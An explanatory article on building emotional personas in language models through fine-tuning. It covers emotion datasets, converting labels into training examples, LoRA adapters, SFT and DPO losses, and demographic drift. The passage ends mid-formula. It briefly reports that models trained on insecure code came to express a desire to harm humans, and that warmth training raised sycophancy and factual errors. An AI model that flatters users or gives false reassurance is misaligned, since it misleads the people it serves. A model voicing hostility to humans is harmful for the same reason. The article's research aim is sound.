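# Fine-tuning language models on emotion data to give them personas, and the effects across demographic groups

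## Emotional personas in language models: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An emotional persona is a character with a marked emotion or emotional manner, such as angry, sad or warm, that the model adopts in its replies. Developers can create one with a written instruction or by training the model further on emotional text. Companies mostly want warm personas, for products that offer companionship or advice, while researchers also want angry or anxious ones that resemble real people. Changing a model's manner can also lead it to make more factual errors and to treat people differently according to their gender, race, age, religion or nationality.

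### From text prediction to personas

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run it over a huge amount of text (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next piece of text better. Doing this well takes a lot of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model needs some procedure for multiplication to continue a worked answer to 347 × 28. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the same job, it needs some representation of David's aims and of what Linda doesn't know.

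A model at this stage can already work as a crude assistant if someone writes the opening of a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant for it to continue. Post-training makes this behaviour reliable. Developers train the model on many such conversations, including requests paired with good answers (instruction training), and adjust its weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. A user can then type just a request and expect an answer.

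A persona is the character a model speaks as, whether it comes from an instruction or from training. The polite helper most people know from chatbots is one of many possible personas. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the model learned to simulate in pre-training, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

One view is that training a model on a reply shifts it towards the sort of character who would give that reply. If so, training on angry replies should also give the model other habits of angry people in books and forums. The best-known example of this kind of side effect does not involve emotion. After researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. When the researchers changed the requests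 to ask openly for insecure code, this broad effect went away, presumably because someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions.

### States, traits and manners

"Emotional" covers several different things, and papers in this field do not always keep them apart.

An emotional state is temporary, so someone can be anxious in the afternoon and fine by evening. A personality trait is a stable tendency. Most work on language models describes traits with the Big Five: openness (roughly, curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between states and traits with a student who writes one panicky email to a professor and one confident one, though his traits are the same in both.

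Harry and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the psychology visible in people's writing is state and how much is trait. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, every post from a different community, and used software to score each post on 26 psychological scales. They modelled a user's profile in a given community as

$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c}$$

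where $\tau_u$ is the user's trait, $\sigma_{u,c}$ the state in that community and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ measurement error. Stable differences between users accounted for about 27% of the variance. Harry and colleagues attribute the rest to state, but their calculation puts state and measurement error in the same bin, so 73% is better read as a ceiling. The error may be large, too: their two scoring methods barely agreed on individual scales, with an average correlation of 0.06. They reply that pure noise would not give such similar figures on all 26 scales. The direction seems believable even if the exact split isn't, and it counts against treating a person, or a simulated person, as a fixed list of traits.

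Warmth is a conversational manner, not an emotional state or one of the Big Five traits. A nurse can be warm to patients while in a bad mood. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. In practice, warm output expresses empathy, uses informal wording and words like "we" and "us", and validates what the user feels.

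People show their personality in many ways besides how they express themselves, but a model can be judged only by its text, so it is easy to confuse its expressive style with its personality traits. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tested this using prompts without fine-tuning. They independently varied three parts of GPT-5.2's instructions: a Big Five trait, a role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and an expressive style (emotional, rational or unspecified). A second model then rated the personality expressed in 1,080 English and 1,080 Japanese dialogues.

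Trait instructions worked much better for some traits than for others. When Nagao and colleagues varied trait and role together in English, the trait instruction explained about 93% of the variation in perceived neuroticism. For openness, it explained 25%, while the role explained 42%. Expressive style also substantially changed how conscientious and agreeable the model seemed, so asking for a more emotional style changes the model's apparent personality too. Nagao and colleagues describe their scores as a language model's estimates of perceived personality, and they had no human ratings to check them against. This matters most for agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, because a second judge model agreed only moderately with the first (a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for neuroticism).

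Fine-tuning further blurs the line between emotional states and traits. A person's anger is normally a state, with a cause and an end. But a model fine-tuned only on angry replies may well answer question after question angrily, even routine ones about train times, in which case its anger is something like a trait.

### What "angry model" means

An "angry model" is a model whose output reads as angry. The phrase describes text and implies nothing about feeling.

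Emotion in a language model involves more than vocabulary. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who experience one of 171 emotions, recorded its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing output) and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns also became active in situations that never name the emotion, such as when a user's dog had died that morning. Strengthening or weakening the patterns changed the model's behaviour, including how often it flattered users.

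Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns of behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. They also found that the patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whoever it belongs to, and saw no sign of a lasting mood in the assistant's persistent neural activity. Experiments on emotional personas don't need to settle whether an AI system could feel anything.

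### Why anyone builds them

The commercial reason for giving models emotional personas is demand for companionship and support. Ibrahim and colleagues note that services such as Replika and Character.ai design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its general-purpose models to be "empathetic" and "engaging". Millions of people now use such systems for company, advice and something like therapy, and a cold reply serves a grieving user badly even if it is accurate.

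Researchers instead give models personas to simulate people. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a large body of work that uses personas to imitate human behaviour. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) lists some of the uses: predicting how people will receive a new product, testing scientific hypotheses, and having groups of agents (copies of a model with different roles) work together. Emotion belongs in such simulations because a panel of simulated survey respondents who are all patient and polite would represent the public poorly.

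*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), another survey, also covers chatbot characters and video games. It sorts personas into demographic ones (defined by social attributes such as age, gender or nationality), real or fictional characters, and copies of particular individuals. An emotional persona can belong to any of these types. An angry pensioner, for example, is both an emotional and a demographic persona.

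These purposes conflict, because a companion should be pleasant and get its facts right, while a simulated respondent should resemble the people it represents, including their mistakes.

### How to set a persona

Developers have three main ways to set a persona.

- **A prompt.** The developer writes an instruction such as "You are an angry customer" ahead of the conversation. The model's weights stay as they were, and the persona goes when the instruction goes.
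- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here one of emotional text, so that the persona needs no instruction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights and leaves the rest fixed, often by means of a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a fixed weight matrix.
- **Activation steering.** The developer adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic has identified patterns of activity that control character traits, which it calls persona vectors, and they can serve for this purpose.

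Much of what researchers know about personas and demographic groups comes from prompted models, and those results may not carry over to models fine-tuned to have a persona.

### Where a demographic attribute enters

Suppose a study reports that a model "treats Nigerian women differently". That could mean at least three things, because the attribute can enter the conversation in three places:

- **The persona the model speaks as:** "You are a Nigerian woman. How should someone ask for a pay rise?"
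- **The user it speaks to:** "I am a Nigerian woman. How should I ask for a pay rise?"
- **The person it speaks about:** "My colleague is a Nigerian woman. How should she ask for a pay rise?"

The literature usually draws only one of the two distinctions needed here. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, from personalization, where it adapts to the user's. Papers on personalization often call the user's profile a "persona" too, which causes confusion. In a study of ChatGPT, OpenAI separates first-person fairness, meaning fair treatment of the user, from third-person fairness, which concerns people an institution uses AI to make decisions about, such as job applicants whose résumés it screens. That study varied only the user's name, which can signal a demographic attribute without anyone stating it.

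Results from the three places are not interchangeable, because a difference between groups means something different in each. If a model does worse at mathematics when told to speak as a woman, it is reproducing a stereotype, but a woman who uses the model without that instruction may still get good answers. If it does worse when the user is a woman, she gets the worse answers. If it rates a woman's résumé lower, the harm falls on someone who may never see the conversation.

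The group named in a persona can also interact with the group mentioned in a question. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas with the instruction "You are a {persona}" and then asked questions that mentioned various social groups. All 18 personas whose own group came up in the questions ranked better for bias against that group than for bias overall. Testing a gay persona only on questions about gay people could therefore make that persona look less biased than it is overall.

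In each of the three places, the quantity of interest is the demographic gap, which is the difference in a measured behaviour between two groups when all else is held equal.

### What should stay fixed

Drift is a change in behaviour that the persona's designers did not intend. The definition needs a standard for intended behaviour, since otherwise any difference between an angry model and a calm one would count as drift. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, can serve as that standard. It has since been revised, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of August 18, 2026 that clarifies, among other things, how models should handle false premises.

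Three requirements in the 2025 text apply directly to personas. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant should treat all demographics equally, though it may discuss or celebrate differences. And a change of style should not change a refusal. In one example, a user asks for instructions, written in iambic pentameter, on how to mail anthrax, and the approved reply declines in verse. Tone itself is adjustable. OpenAI classes warmth and professionalism as "guidelines", which a user can override just by writing casually, but only an explicit instruction can override accuracy or the rule against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy).

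When a model's persona changes, its tone and wording may vary, but its facts, refusals and equal treatment of users should stay the same. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a comparable norm that places honesty above helpfulness when the two conflict.

Tone and substance are sometimes hard to separate. In one *Model Spec* example, a user confesses to having cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. A sympathetic reply is fine, but "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" is a violation because nobody can know that. Training for warmth might encourage such sentences. OpenAI exempts role-play and creative writing from the accuracy rule, so a model playing a flat-earther in a video game can say the earth is flat. Likewise, a simulated survey respondent can express a false belief that many real respondents hold, and a difference between demographic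 groups may be what the researcher set out to reproduce. Companion apps are a harder case, but a user who asks one about a drug dose surely expects the truth.

Drift is also measured against the base model, which here means the model before persona fine-tuning. (Many papers reserve the term for a model with pre-training only.) Base models also make factual errors and show demographic gaps, so a fault in an angry model is not by itself evidence that the anger caused it. A change in average behavior also doesn't show whether the gap between groups has changed. Making a model equally rude to everyone is a change in tone that its designers wanted, but the model has drifted if it is ruder to users of one nationality than another and the base model was not.

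## Emotion and personality datasets, and how they become training examples

To fine-tune a model to have an emotional persona, a developer needs hundreds or thousands of replies written in that persona's style, and few datasets contain them ready-made. Researchers built most emotion datasets to train software that recognises emotion, so these datasets pair human writing with labels such as "anger" or "joy". A developer has to reverse the pairs, so that the model receives the label and learns to produce the writing. In some newer datasets, language models wrote the replies.

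### The main datasets

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) contains Reddit comments that people labeled by emotion. ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, is a 1990s collection of people's own accounts of emotional events. EmpatheticDialogues (2019) and ESConv (2021) contain conversations between two crowd workers, one of whom listens or gives support. Language models wrote the replies in *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *PersonaFuse* (Tang, Yang and Abbasi, 2025).

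| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the text | Labels | Who chose the labels | Demographic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 58,009 comments | Reddit users, 2005 to 2019 | 27 emotions, plus neutral | 82 raters from India | None for individual authors |
| ISEAR | About 8,000 sentences | About 3,000 people from different cultures | 7 emotions | Set by the questionnaire | Sex, age, religion, country |
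| EmpatheticDialogues | About 25,000 conversations | Crowd workers | 32 emotions | The speaker, before the conversation | None for individual speakers |
| ESConv | Just over 1,000 conversations | Crowd workers | Emotion, problem, support strategy | The participants | None for individual speakers |
| BIG5-CHAT | 100,000 single-turn dialogues | Language models | High or low on one Big Five trait | Set before generation | None per dialogue |
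| PersonaFuse corpus | 98,838 queries with replies | Queries from public collections, replies by a model | Ten trait levels, on or off | The same model | None among the labels |

The GoEmotions labels are readers' guesses about which emotions a comment's writer expressed. Three raters read each comment without seeing its author or forum, and chose every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If no two of them agreed on an emotion, two more raters labeled the comment. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%. The emotions are also very unevenly represented, with admiration appearing 30 times as often as grief, even though Demszky and colleagues tried to balance the selection.

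In ISEAR, the person who had the feeling also wrote the text, so nobody had to guess what the writer felt. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025), which compares how well models detect emotion, calls ISEAR the oldest and most cited dataset of its kind.

The two conversational datasets, EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, separate the person with the feeling from the person who responds to it. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (Sreedar, Pillay and Patade, 2026) describes how a speaker in EmpatheticDialogues begins with a personal situation and a listener replies in ways that acknowledge and validate the speaker's feelings. Because the emotion label applies to the speaker, training a model on the listeners' lines from "sad" conversations should produce one that comforts sad people, while training it on the speakers' lines should produce one that sounds sad. ESConv also labels what the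 supporter is doing in each message, such as asking a question or giving reassurance, which makes it a natural source for warm personas.

BIG5-CHAT began with 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with Big Five scores for its author. For each trait, Li and colleagues called the top third of scores "high" and the bottom third "low". They then fine-tuned a small Llama model to finish posts at a requested level, and used this "expert" to steer a larger Llama model while it wrote replies. At each step, both models give a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adds the scores up:

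$$z^{\text{combined}} = z^{\text{base}} + 0.5\, z^{\text{expert}}$$

The situations came from SODA, a set of everyday dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote. Li and colleagues took 10,000 of these dialogues and generated ten replies to each, one showing a high level and one a low level of each trait. Although the dataset draws on human writing, no human wrote the dialogues.

Two graduate students compared 200 of these replies with replies from the larger model under a plain instruction to show the trait. On average, they thought the BIG5-CHAT reply expressed the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%. The Facebook scores deserve some suspicion, though. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the posts distinguished high from low 94% of the time, but one trained on student essays, which averaged 672 words, was right only 50 to 60% of the time, little better than chance. Li and colleagues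 attributed this to differences between introspective essays and casual posts. It is also possible that the scores track wording more closely than personality.

For PersonaFuse, Tang and colleagues drew 100,000 queries from four public collections, which include real conversations with ChatGPT. A single model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, noted the social and practical cues in each query, picked the traits that a good reply should express, and wrote the reply. Tang and colleagues then discarded outputs in the wrong format, such as those with no traits. This filter doesn't catch labels that are correctly formatted but wrong.

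### Turning a label into an instruction

An invented comment in the style of GoEmotions might read, "They moved my appointment again and nobody even called." To train a model to recognise emotion, a developer gives it the comment and asks for the emotion label. To train it to express emotion, the developer gives it the label and asks for the comment.

1. **Settle the label.** Suppose two raters chose annoyance and one chose disappointment. When Demszky and colleagues trained their own classifier, they dropped any label that only one rater had chosen. The same rule leaves annoyance.
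2. **Move the label into the instruction.** It becomes "Reply as someone who is annoyed."
3. **Find something to reply to.** GoEmotions contains single comments without the message before them, so the developer either leaves this part empty or invents a message.
4. **Make the comment the target,** meaning the text that the model should learn to produce.

| Part of the example | For recognising emotion | For expressing emotion |
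|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Name the emotion in this comment. | Reply as someone who is annoyed. |
| Input | They moved my appointment again and nobody even called. | Your appointment is now on Thursday. |
| Target | Annoyance | They moved my appointment again and nobody even called. |

The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable. If $q$ is the instruction and input together, and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the target, it minimises

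$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$. Only the words of the target count towards the sum. The label affects the result solely as part of the text that comes before them.

Li and colleagues used this format for their Facebook expert. In one example, the instruction specifies high openness, the input is the first five words of a post ("who's got time to eat?") and the target is the rest, "I'll just have a can of frosting." *Enhancing Collective Intelligence in Large Language Models Through Emotional Integration* (2025) similarly puts GoEmotions comments into an emotion-based prompt template and uses them to train a LoRA adapter.

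Developers also have to decide whether to keep the label in the instruction. Li and colleagues kept it and used the same kind of instruction to test their fine-tuned models, so those personas depend on a prompt as well as on training. To train a model that is annoyed without being told to be, a developer would keep only the annoyed examples and remove the emotion from the instruction.

### Recognising emotion and expressing it

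The reversal is easy to program, but some of the training data it produces is doubtful. An annoyed patient could believably say the invented comment above, but it is a useless reply from a clinic's chatbot, which should explain how to change the appointment. GoEmotions comments are 3 to 30 tokens long, and most don't answer a request for help. A model that imitates them may well pick up their brevity and unhelpfulness along with their emotion.

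Labels also favour emotions that are obvious from the words. Demszky and colleagues found that raters agreed most on emotions with clear verbal markers, such as "thanks" for gratitude, and least on grief and nervousness. The words most typical of anger include "hate" and several forms of one swear word. A model fine-tuned on the anger comments would probably swear a lot, but people can also express anger by being coldly polite. Raters who see a polite comment out of context have little chance of recognising the anger. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of GoEmotions in which more labels fitted a comment when its context was absent.

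A single label doesn't show what caused an emotion or what it is directed at. The annoyed comment is about a clinic, but another comment with the same label might insult the person it answers, and training on that would teach a chatbot something very different. Sreedar and colleagues object to treating emotion as a matter of picking labels, and give the example of someone who feels both relieved and guilty after ending a long relationship. ISEAR includes causes, but its texts report past events, so they would be better for teaching a model to tell a story about being ashamed than to sound ashamed.

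It is also easy to confuse the user's emotion with the one the reply should express. In an example from the PersonaFuse paper, a user is nervous about losing a week's pay after an employer cancelled a shift. The labelling step detected the nervousness and assigned "high neuroticism" to the reply, along with high agreeableness and high conscientiousness. Tang and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the user's anxiety. But elsewhere they say that an anxious user needs a reply with high agreeableness and low neuroticism, which seems much more sensible.

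### Rewriting replies in a new tone

Developers can avoid many of these problems by starting with good assistant replies and changing only their tone. In BIG5-CHAT, by contrast, replies to the same message differ in both substance and style. Li and colleagues point out that some high-neuroticism replies treat a minor mishap as a catastrophe, and that some low-agreeableness replies accuse the other person of selfish motives without evidence. A model trained on those replies would learn to misjudge situations as well as to sound worried or rude.

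Ibrahim and colleagues used rewriting for their study of warm models. They began with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, removed sexual and other unsuitable material, and sorted the rest into six types, such as factual questions, advice and refusals. They sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, and GPT-4o rewrote every reply to be warmer. Including refusals mattered because a model trained only on helpful answers might learn to stop refusing.

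*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, includes the full instructions. They require GPT-4o to keep all facts, leave code, equations and quotations unchanged, and add little to the length. Within those limits, it should reassure the user and write as if to a trusted friend. A second set of instructions produced cold versions by removing warmth and keeping the information. Training on both versions lets researchers separate the effects of warmth from those of fine-tuning in general.

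The check on content was fairly limited. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, and in the preprint they describe a manual review of 50 warm and 50 cold pairs. Fifty is about 1.4% of the warm replies, so even if all 50 had no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or around 200 altered replies. A developer who wanted more certainty could list the factual claims in each original and its rewrite, and look for any that were added, dropped or changed.

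The instructions to add warmth and preserve content can also conflict, because reassurance often contains a claim, such as the example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* of promising that a girlfriend will forgive someone. Adding such a claim to a reply that didn't make it changes the reply's content. So when a warm model makes more errors, it is hard to rule out that the rewrites are partly responsible.

### When emotions and social groups are linked

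Suppose that young men wrote most of the angry comments in a dataset. A model fine-tuned on those comments would learn to sound angry and to sound like a young man at the same time, since nothing in the training separates the two. For an emotion $e$ and social groups $g$, the model learns to imitate

$$p(\text{text} \mid e) = \sum_{g} p(\text{text} \mid e, g)\; p(g \mid e)$$

The last factor is each group's share of the texts with that label. If a group wrote 30% of all the texts but 60% of the angry ones, an angry persona will lean towards that group's way of writing.

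Labels can link one group to anger even when the groups are equally angry. If raters are quicker to see anger in one group's slang, they will label more of its comments as angry. A model trained on angry comments about immigrants might also become angrier whenever a user brings up immigration, regardless of who wrote those comments.

Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users lean young and male and that the site skews towards toxic and offensive language. They also say the labels are likely to be affected by the raters' shared background as native English speakers from India. They cite earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. This is mildly reassuring, but people who share emotional categories can still disagree about whether a particular American joke is hostile. BIG5-CHAT also skews young. Its source posts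 came from Facebook users with a median age of 22, so its examples of neuroticism largely reflect how neurotic young people write on Facebook.

Demszky and colleagues reviewed comments that mention social identities and removed those that were offensive about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. They also replaced people's names and religious terms with placeholders, which makes it harder for a model to connect an emotion with a faith. But the raters saw the original words. If the name of a religion made some raters more likely to choose "anger", the label would still carry that bias after the word was replaced. The paper doesn't test whether this happened.

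These facts also don't establish that emotion and social group are linked in GoEmotions. The dataset doesn't include the commenters' age, gender or nationality, so nobody can calculate $p(g \mid e)$ from it. A young, male user base could make every emotion in the dataset sound young and male, even if young men wrote the same share of the angry comments as of the grateful ones. ISEAR is better in this respect because its questionnaire covered all seven emotions for each person, so each group's share should be about the same for every emotion.

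Some synthetic datasets deliberately link emotion to demographic traits. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, Inoshita and Harada (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini detailed personas, including age, gender, religion and income, and asked it to express a chosen emotion as each person would. They generated 3,500 texts, 500 for each of six emotions and a neutral category. They meant the data for emotion recognition, where variety is useful. A developer who reused it to train an angry persona would also teach it GPT-4.1-mini's assumptions, which may be stereotypes, about how, say, a poor elderly Buddhist sounds when angry.

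Tone rewriting avoids part of this problem because the warm and cold versions come from the same conversations, with the same users and topics. The rewriting model could still introduce a link of its own. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to show empathy that suits the user's situation, and it might offer more comfort to a user who mentions being a woman than to one who mentions being a man. A developer could test for this before training by changing the gender in the user's message, having GPT-4o rewrite the same reply again, and comparing the two rewrites.

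## How a low-rank adapter learns a persona

Once a developer has emotional replies in the right format, the next step is to train the model to write such replies itself. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new persona for a model with 175 billion weights requires storing another 175 billion numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, made up of far fewer numbers.

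### The added matrices

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. As the model processes a piece of text, it represents each token as a vector $x$ and repeatedly multiplies such vectors by these matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W$ is the original matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. It stays fixed.
- $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only these two.
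- $r$ is the rank, which the developer chooses in advance and which is much smaller than $d$ or $k$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how strongly the addition counts.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 8 billion weights, contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ contain 65,536 weights each, so the developer trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the original number.

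The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it can't be just any matrix of that size. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$ and $b_i$ the $i$-th column of $B$, the adapter adds this to the layer's output:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

Each term adds $b_i$ in proportion to how far the input points in the direction $a_i$. At rank 16, the adapter can respond to 16 features of the input at that layer, each with its own fixed direction of adjustment. In an angry persona, one term might respond to signs that a reply is beginning and push the model towards exasperated wording, though real adapters probably spread this effect over many terms and layers.

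Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, even though the full matrices had a rank as high as 12,288. Their tasks included summarising conversations and writing database queries, so this doesn't prove that a persona can be learned with such a low rank. But it would make sense if it could, because the model has already learned from pre-training how angry people write, and the adapter only has to make it write that way by default.

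Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first update.

In one GPT-3 setup, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a company could store the shared model and a hundred personas in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. The company can also add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ before running the model, so that the persona doesn't slow it down, and subtract it later to switch personas.

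### Learning from single replies

LoRA determines which weights can change, and the developer still needs a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, uses the loss from the previous section. For a whole conversation with the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

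where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for everything else.

Leaving the user's words out of the loss matters for emotional data because the user and the assistant often express different emotions. A user may be distraught while the assistant is calm, and if the loss included both sides, the adapter would learn to write both kinds of message. It would also learn how users write, including any wording habits associated with their age or nationality.

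To see what this loss rewards, consider a single token. The model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change each score, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = w_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's score and lowers the rest. These changes are largest when the model assigned the correct token a low probability.

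Suppose the target reply is "Ugh, fine. Your appointment is on Thursday." The base model might give "Ugh" a probability of 0.02 and, with the appointment details in its context, give "Thursday" 0.95. "Ugh" then has a loss of 3.91 and a push of 0.98, while "Thursday" has a loss and a push of about 0.05 each. Most of the learning therefore comes from words that the base model was unlikely to write.

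Training pushes hard to raise the probability of words to which the base model assigned low probability. This helps with tone rewriting, where the new words should mostly convey tone. But an unfounded reassurance that slipped into a warm rewrite would also have had low probability, so training pushes hard to make it likelier too. The loss rewards the model for reproducing the text, regardless of whether it is warm, angry or true.

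### Learning from pairs of replies

A pair of replies to the same message, one with the trait and one without it, can show which features the model should learn in a way that a single example can't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on such pairs.

Its starting point is an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first train a separate model to predict which replies people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on those predictions without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal result of that process, $\pi$, satisfies

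$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving reply $y$ to message $x$ (a different $r$ from LoRA's rank), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to calculate, but it depends only on the message. It therefore cancels when one compares two replies to the same message, and the developer can train on the comparison directly:

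$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta h_w - \beta h_l\right)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training averages it over all pairs. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term $h_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply $y_w$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The term $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected reply. With LoRA, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be the same model with its adapter switched off.

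Say a user writes, "They cancelled my train and I'll miss my interview." To train an anxious persona, the developer might prefer a reply that expresses worry about what the employer will think over one that calmly suggests sending an email. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the anxious reply by 5 and lowers that of the calm reply by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket becomes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the loss drops to about 0.13.

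This pair's weight in the gradient also falls, to about a quarter of its initial value, because the model now ranks the replies correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model reaches the same loss with a change of only 4 in the log probabilities, compared with 20 here.

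"Direct Preference Optimization" tested training models to control the sentiment of the text they wrote, which is close to giving them an emotional persona. Its method, DPO, controlled sentiment better than the standard reinforcement learning method. The models had at most 6 billion weights, which was small even at the time.

DPO is useful for personas mainly because it raises the probability of one reply while lowering that of the other. If both replies mention the email, are equally long and have good grammar, the two effects largely cancel on those features, and the model learns mostly from what differs between the replies. This works well if they differ only in anxiety, but if the anxious replies are also longer, the model will learn to be long-winded too.

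### Ten adapters for the Big Five

Developers call this character training, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) defines as post-training designed to put traits, values and manner into a model's weights. It uses ordinary training algorithms, and the leading AI companies have done most of it without documenting it publicly.

*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public study of personality adapters. For each Big Five trait, the researchers trained an amplifier adapter to raise it and a suppressor adapter to lower it. They did this on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. All six had already been post-trained, so the adapters changed an existing helpful assistant.

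The training had three steps, adapted from an existing recipe called Open Character Training:

1. **Write a constitution.** This is a short description of the character in the first person. It specifies that the model is high (or low) in one trait, is unlike someone at the other extreme, and does not vary on the remaining four.
2. **Train on pairs.** A larger "teacher" model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote a reply with the trait and a reply without it for each prompt. The smaller model then trained on these pairs with DPO.
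3. **Train on the model's own text.** The model reflected on its character and held conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforced the trait. After this step the model also described itself as having the trait.

The most important change to the original recipe was to have the teacher write the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones. In Open Character Training, the model being trained writes the rejected replies, so each pair differs not only in personality but in everything else that distinguishes the two models, such as vocabulary, length and general ability. Baines and colleagues found that, with this change, the traits were less entangled and amplifiers and suppressors had more reliably opposite effects, as one would expect if DPO learns whatever differs within a pair.

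They measured personality in two ways. A multiple-choice questionnaire recorded how the adapted model described itself, and a language model, calibrated against a human-validated panel, judged the personality visible in the adapted model's writing. By both measures, each of the ten adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shifted its target trait more than the other four. The adapters reduced scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics only slightly or not at all.

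The evidence is more limited for the other five models, which were mostly given only the questionnaire and one knowledge test. A questionnaire is a weak test of behaviour because a model could learn to describe itself as anxious without writing anxiously.

### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

A trained adapter is a set of numbers to add to the original weights, so a developer can also add half of it, or twice as much, or several adapters at once:

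$$W' = W + \sum_j s_j\,\Delta W_j$$

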